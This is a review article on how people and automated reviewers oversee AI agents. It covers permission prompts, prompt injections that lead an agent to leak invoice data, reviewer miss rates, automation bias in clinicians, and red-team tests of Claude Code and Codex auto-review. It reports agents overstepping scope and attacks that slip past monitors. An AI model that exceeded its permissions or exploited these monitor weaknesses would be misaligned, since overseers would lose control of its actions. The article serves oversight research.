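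The agent reads a supplier's note containing a prompt injection, which leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. It is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A reviewer who checks each of these will approve the request, and the auditor will receive the rows the user said not to send.

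Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. To catch the invoice problem, the reviewer has to know what the user prohibited, which file the agent is about to send and what the agent put in it. An ordinary permission prompt shows at most which file the agent is about to send.

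The researchers built four approval screens, each offering more help than the last, and tested them on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
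| Exact action | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The user's original instructions and every earlier step as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised evidence | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the action's result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last screen quotes the user's restriction at the top. It states just above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The reviewer can open the steps that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

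Approvals of harmful requests fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with organised evidence and 39 of 120 with the full log. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per screen, the experiment was too small to show whether organising the evidence reduced harmful approvals. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

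However, the median decision took twice as long with the last screen as with the first, and people rated the work as much more demanding (43 against 27 on a 100-point scale). They also refused more sound requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. At those rates and times, if the electricity supplier's employee used the last screen for all 1,000 daily requests, the work would take about nine hours instead of four and a half, and the employee would refuse 141 sound requests instead of 83. Refusals would probably be less common in a real queue, where few requests are malicious. Even so, a screen like this is better suited to the riskiest 100 requests than to all 1,000.

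Some violations depended on a chain of several files, each made from the one before. People who saw either of the two fullest screens approved seven of 30 such requests. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain and suggest adding a small diagram of where the file came from.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a real system, a monitoring program has to work out where each file came from, and a violation it misses never appears on the screen. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of the cumulative ones, but only 60% without its record of which files came from which, and 20% without its running record of the task. Looking at one action at a time is therefore a problem for automated reviewers as well as people. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice a wrong statement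 from the program.

Many players of a timed browser game about approving a coding agent's commands fell into a similar trap. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players most often missed the threat "npm run analyze", which looks like a routine request to analyse a program but runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. Although the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address, 65% of players approved the command. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

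The game was short and rushed, and its creator does not present it as an academic study. But it supports stating the consequence beside the button, because evidence a few lines above was easy to ignore.

### Finding mistakes in an agent's record

People often leave an agent to work unwatched, then decide whether to accept the finished result, with a long record of the agent's steps as evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

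In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six people, three of whom noticed but still didn't get the right answer. The agent's record included its reasoning, each action and screenshots, but people found it repetitive and hard to return to.

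The researchers then tried shorter summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they recognised 65%. The tasks differed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price.

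For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the evidence in a new screen. Half the answers were wrong. People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new screen and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the new screen, they recognised wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

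The checklist may have caused this false confidence because it relied on the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program instead recorded what the agent actually did, regardless of what the agent reported. Their volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the organised evidence than with any other screen. The two studies differ too much to prove that the source of the evidence explains their different results, but there is an obvious case for avoiding ticks that merely repeat the agent's claims.

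*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that people who missed errors were often highly confident. In the experiment, 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language, each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

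People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, so five more minutes of reading might not have caught the remaining defects.

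A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one that had failed the check, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second group is very small, so the difference needs to be confirmed by further research. If it holds up, an occasional alarm would do little to keep reviewers careful for the rest of the day.

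People can also be involved before the agent acts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions by as much once they appeared. Reviewing the plan early can thus reduce p, the base rate in the earlier formula, without improving d, the detection rate, as much.

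Supervising an agent can also protect people from some of their own mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and several said their focus had narrowed.

### Why the detection rates differ so much

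The table below sets the main results side by side. They measure somewhat different things, from refusing a command to repairing a program.

| Study | How common harmful or faulty items were | What people were doing | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Coding, with no warning about dangerous commands | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | Coding with an agent, knowing that the check was incomplete | 39% |
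| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% of actions | Supervising a new assistant | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% of requests | Reviewing requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Playing a game about spotting threats | About 66% |

Detection was by far the lowest where the harmful item was both rare and unannounced. The obvious explanation is the prevalence effect. The browser game allows a rough test of it, because its players, like Anthropic's testers, judged a coding agent's commands. The players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of the commands the company considered clearly dangerous.

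In the baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and two colleagues, rarity raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, which multiplies the odds of a miss by 5.7. In the game, the same multiplier would raise the miss rate from 12% to 43% for obviously destructive commands and from 34% to 74% for all threats. Both results are below 86%, which suggests that rarity explains a large part of the gap but that a good deal remains unexplained. The estimate is crude, since nobody knows whether the multiplier for pictures of luggage also applies to code.

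The lack of warning probably explains some of the remainder. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used AI agents that had a security problem in every task. They noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time with only a general disclaimer at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Hidden defects were equally common in both halves of the session, but people saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the rest. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice must have helped too, so the increase can't be attributed to a warning alone.

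The testers also had other work competing for their attention, as in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The prompts interrupted the testers' coding, whereas the game's players and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests.

Players of the game also refused many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the game's high detection rate therefore reflects indiscriminate refusal, which loses players only points in a game but would make an agent almost useless at work. Without the testers' false rejection rate, it is impossible to say how much of the gap between players and testers this explains.

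Rarity doesn't explain the misses in the other two studies. In Yan's study, overreach made up more than a third of the actions, and people who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreach, often because they didn't mind it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were malicious, and people with the conventional prompt approved 55% of those because the prompt left out the facts they needed. Raising the share of harmful requests would not have fixed either problem.

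A cleaner test would give the same commands to the same kind of developer, working on a real project, and vary only how often dangerous commands appear and whether the developers have been warned about them. Hossain and colleagues call for part of this, a study that varies how common violations are. For now, 13.6% is the best available estimate for a busy developer answering permission prompts. The 76% that their volunteers reached with the fullest screen is closer to what an attentive reviewer can do when half the requests are bad and the reviewer has no other task.

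## Experiments in which people check AI-written text and advice

A permission prompt shows the reviewer one action to accept or refuse, while a content gate shows a page of text in which most sentences are correct but any could be wrong. For example, the agent writing the electricity supplier's letter about the March tariff might give the wrong unit rate or omit the customer's right to change supplier without paying an exit fee. The reviewer has to look up the correct rate to find the error, which can take as long as writing the sentence. Nothing in the letter points to the missing right, so the reviewer will notice the omission only if they already know about it.

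*Flow-by-Flow* describes another difficulty in checking AI-written text. Readers must first work out whether a passage is a factual claim, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different kind of check. Someone reading a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature. Readers would still have to do this work if models were more accurate. People also tend to believe text that is easy to read, and AI models write fluently even when they are wrong. In one case in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary of a patient's record described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate", and the sentence was as easy to read as it would have been with the correct word.

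An AI-written draft saves no time if checking it takes too long. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians who tried AI-drafted replies to patients needed to edit nearly all of them. Many felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a similar result from an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which the drafts often missed clinical context.

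### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

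Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those three, the planted errors cut correct diagnoses in the other cases from about 90% to about 62%. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

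Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help.

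The published counts also show how well the physicians worked as reviewers of CORA, which is the question that matters for an approval gate.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), but wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. They would have been about five percentage points more accurate if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

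When the physicians here rejected a correct answer, they kept or chose a wrong one of their own, whereas rejecting a sound item at an ordinary approval gate causes a delay. A reviewer who can only send a draft back does less damage than one who can rewrite it, at least when the draft is usually better than the rewrite.

Expertise helps people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Expertise made a similar difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment.

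A trial with pathologists had much more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without an AI model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 of those 120 (10%) in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the wrong prediction.

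The two experiments' results differ partly because Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong, so many of the wrong suggestions concerned mammograms that the radiologists could otherwise read correctly. A real model's mistakes probably fall more often on difficult samples, which the pathologist may have misjudged even without the advice. The pathology trial suggests that planted errors can exaggerate how much harm a good model's advice does in practice.

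### Errors of omission

None of these experiments set out to test what happens when the AI system leaves something out. In *From Process to Evidence*, James Williams (2026), who works at a New York appellate court, separates errors of commission, such as an invented court case, from errors of omission, such as a binding precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can check an invented case against a legal database, but to find a missing precedent, the lawyer has to repeat the research that the tool was supposed to do. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal the omission "even in principle".

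Omissions are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all the errors. A separate evaluation of 12,999 sentences, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. (A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the source material.)

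Experts have expectations about what a text should contain, whereas Williams' argument applies to a reviewer who considers only what is on the page. For example, a doctor who reads a note about chest pain expects to see whether the pain spreads to the arm. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that specialists who reviewed AI-drafted documents for drug regulators also noticed missing group sizes, doses and control results. The required contents of such documents are largely fixed, which makes omissions easier to notice. A missing legal precedent is harder to notice because lawyers don't have a list of every relevant case.

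AI reviewers have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in accurate clinical notes, then tested whether AI models with access to the consultation transcript would score the damaged note below the original. Across eight designs, the models did so in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed. Guessing would give 50%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Together the systems caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

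A person may add the most where an AI reviewer is weakest, but people may still miss most omissions, and most errors of any kind. *One note in three* (2026) cites a comparison in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all the automated reviewer's findings were real, the clinicians missed errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. However, the comparison comes from a vendor, and the clinicians may have deliberately ignored small discrepancies.

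Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for legal text. Williams reports that studies of legal AI tools measure how often a tool fails, but not how likely a lawyer is to catch the failure. New York's model court rule, which judges may adopt, nevertheless tells people who use AI, including those without a lawyer, to "carefully review" their filings.

### Marking the doubtful sentences

One way to help reviewers is to show them where errors are likely to be. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people answered questions about a fictional company's internal documents, working from an AI-written answer with the documents one click away and a five-minute limit. The researchers had planted one or two errors in 63 of the 100 AI-written answers.

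| What the screen showed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Colours and a short explanation of each problem | 86.9% |

Plain highlighting gave a clear improvement. The further gain from using two colours could be due to chance, and the explanations brought no measurable gain. Yet when people ranked the screens by usefulness, they tended to prefer those with more information, including the explanations. A company that let its reviewers choose the screen would probably end up with the one with explanations and see no added improvement.

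People got these results with almost perfect highlighting, as the model marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. Even so, people with the best screen answered one question in eight wrong. People did worse in a small additional test in which the researchers deliberately switched the labels.

Errors are harder to flag in real documents. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors inserted into the citations. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%. These scores suggest that about six in ten of its warnings were false. A lawyer who used it would spend much of the time checking sound citations and might soon start to ignore the warnings.

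### Linked sources and explanations

Linking each claim to a source should make checking easier, but whether it makes people safer depends on what they find when they follow the link. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. In 48 cases, a physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a different one. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported CORA's answer.

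It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to the sources, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But a misleading source is persuasive for the same reason as a good one.

The study did not assign physicians to see good or bad support, so the results don't prove that the sources changed their minds. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were so few cases.

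*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people rely less on wrong answers. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, although it seems to contradict it. Sources protect a reader who opens one and sees that it doesn't support the AI system's claim, but they do little for a reader who finds a passage on the right topic with the right words in it.

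Explanations have worked less well than sources. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also describes research on confidence scores, in which people's trust came to match the scores but their decisions were no more accurate. A reader who sees a confidence score of 80% knows that one in five such answers is wrong, but can't tell from the score whether a particular answer is.

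### Forming a judgement first

Many people recommend that reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI system's answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI system, CORA, was wrong. They might have abandoned more if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), compared having an AI system give the first opinion with having it give the second. In both cases, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources. Neither result suggests that the order matters enough to make a weak approval check effective. Having the reviewer go first also has a drawback for text, because a reviewer who writes the letter before reading the agent's draft doesn't need the draft.

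### Warnings, ratings and labels

A specific warning has worked better than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. Everyone had access to ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages of the judgements of three AI models from different families.

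Physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that bad advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians received the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems likely to have accounted for most of the improvement, since only it indicated which cases to doubt. In effect the physicians got a second opinion from the three models, and that opinion will be wrong whenever the models share ChatGPT's mistake.

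An accuracy figure might do harm if it is too high. *Counting the Bandages* told AI reviewers that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true figure was 30%, and they made about seven fewer checks per review. They corrected a wrong figure whenever they looked up the line that exposed it, so they missed errors because they hadn't looked. A company should be careful about telling its reviewers that the agent is 97% accurate if that figure comes from a test unlike the work they review.

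The evidence for simply labelling text as AI-generated is weaker. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but they didn't read them any more closely, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't count how many the reviewers found, so it remains unknown whether the labels improved the reviews.

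### Checklists

A checklist can help reviewers find omissions by giving them something to compare the draft with. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers detected some omissions when told to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes had not worked well enough to be usable. One version of the list method caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions did better than guessing but still missed most of the notes with omissions.

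The same method should also work for human reviewers. For the tariff letter, someone would list in advance what every letter must contain (the old rate, the new rate, the date, the right to switch), and the reviewer would check the letter for each item. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar approach for summaries of sworn witness statements, in which a tool shows the reviewer omissions and unsupported claims.

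The list of facts has to come from somewhere other than the draft. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, a checklist filled in from the agent's own record made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A list that the drafting model extracted could fail in the same way, by leaving out whatever the model had overlooked.

### When people and AI do better together

The largest summary of the evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average result with AI above about 70% of the results that people achieve alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI system's performance alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

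The same three researchers found this pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI, and their analysis from that year helps to explain it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the person was better at the task than the AI system, the combination beat either one alone by 0.46. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI system alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in the same data, combinations lost performance on decisions but gained it on creating content.

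This is the strongest evidence for content gates. A customer-service employee who knows the supplier's customers and the complaints the last price letter caused can probably improve an agent's draft, but an employee who has to check a complicated tariff calculation may well make it worse.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, general cardiologists who worked with an AI model on 107 cases recorded hallucinations in eight of them, including findings that appeared in no scan report. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the model often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it. A reviewer who can question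 an agent, rather than only approve or refuse its draft, may therefore get a better draft.

The average loss of 0.35 is measured against whichever did better in each experiment, the people or the AI system. This is a demanding standard, because a company rarely knows in advance which will do better. Choosing the winner afterwards also raises the standard, since the winner may have done better partly by luck. Most of these experiments measure average performance, which can hide the value of a reviewer who makes many drafts slightly worse but stops one that would have led to a lawsuit.

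AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they treat their findings about what makes human-AI combinations succeed as exploratory. The most useful of these findings for a gate is that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For the tariff letters, a program could compare every rate with the price list while the employee checks the tone and looks for anything the customer needs to know that the agent left out.

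## Automated reviewers tested as a replacement for people

In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. Real overreach often looks more ordinary, as when an agent deletes a colleague's files along with the user's, and automated reviewers have done much worse in tests of such cases.

### How Claude Code handles a request

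Suppose a programmer at the electricity supplier asks Claude Code to correct a date in the tariff letter and "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of the code that programmers create while working on a change. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes how "auto mode" handles each action the agent proposes.

The programmer's own rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule opens a permission prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action through. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything skip review.

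If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, so it corrects the date at once. Most other actions go to the automated reviewer, a second AI model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default). The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups, but not the contents of files or web pages. A separate check scans those contents for prompt injections and warns the agent about any it finds.

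Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the review has two stages. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of its employees' sound actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

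The reviewer applies "hard" and "soft" refusals, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide. No approval in the conversation can override a hard refusal, and the built-in one covers sending private data or code outside the organisation. Soft refusals cover destructive actions, and a listed exception or an explicit request from the user can lift them. A request to "force-push this branch", which overwrites the shared copy, is explicit enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. If the supplier's agent responds to the vaguer request by trying to delete branches from the shared server, the reviewer should block it, because the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

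When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. When the agent runs unattended, nobody can answer a prompt, so the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The reviewer enforces these limits but rereads them from the conversation each time. In a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and lose the message that set a limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

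### How Codex differs

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs routine actions inside a sandbox without review. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website, go to the automated reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it receives the results of the agent's earlier actions and can look up missing facts. This gives it better evidence but also exposes it to any instructions hidden in that material. The reviewer interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

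*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer route, so three questions reached a user instead of 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, this mostly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests they would allow. On synthetic cases, it stopped 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of three serious kinds of prompt injection. It stopped 90.2% of prompt injection when deletion and data tampering were included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

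### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had outside companies attack its reviewer before making auto mode the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that worked. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

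Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, because Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to them. The reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic doesn't report how many sound actions the strengthened reviewer blocked. A reviewer that had only become stricter could show the same improvement, so the test doesn't show how much its judgement improved.

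A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This is a good result for the Claude models but shows very little about their automated reviewer. With no reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards succeeded 19.03% of the time, and auto-review mode, which includes the sandbox, prevented about two-thirds of those successes. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for OpenAI's safeguards than for Anthropic's reviewer.

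The 720 attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, so finding no successes is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar scenarios. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply.

Willison responded that he would like to see more independent confirmation. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, one attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger points out that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. But an attacker can keep looking until one method works, whereas a test averages over a fixed list of attacks.

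### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above, from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

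Users chose their own mode, and some probably kept manual approval on because their work was risky. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode prevents more than half of serious accidents. In manual mode, a broad "allow" rule may also have let some harmful commands run without a prompt, so the comparison may cover more than people's answers to prompts.

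The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

Using a model to grade the harm adds another possible bias. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, it will tend to undercount the harm that the reviewer let through. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with human graders.

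Two facts do support the finding. The gap appeared at every severity level tested, and auto-mode sessions can run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do damage. The finding is encouraging but weak. Anthropic could get much better evidence by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting serious accidents in all their sessions.

### Ambiguous requests

The independent tests are less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 jobs such as cancelling computing tasks and deleting old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but is deliberately unclear on some other point, such as exactly which items the agent may touch.

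In testing, Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all changes never reached its automated reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files, which auto mode normally allows. Among the actions the reviewer did check, it let through 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the jobs with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The table compares both studies with the companies' own figures.

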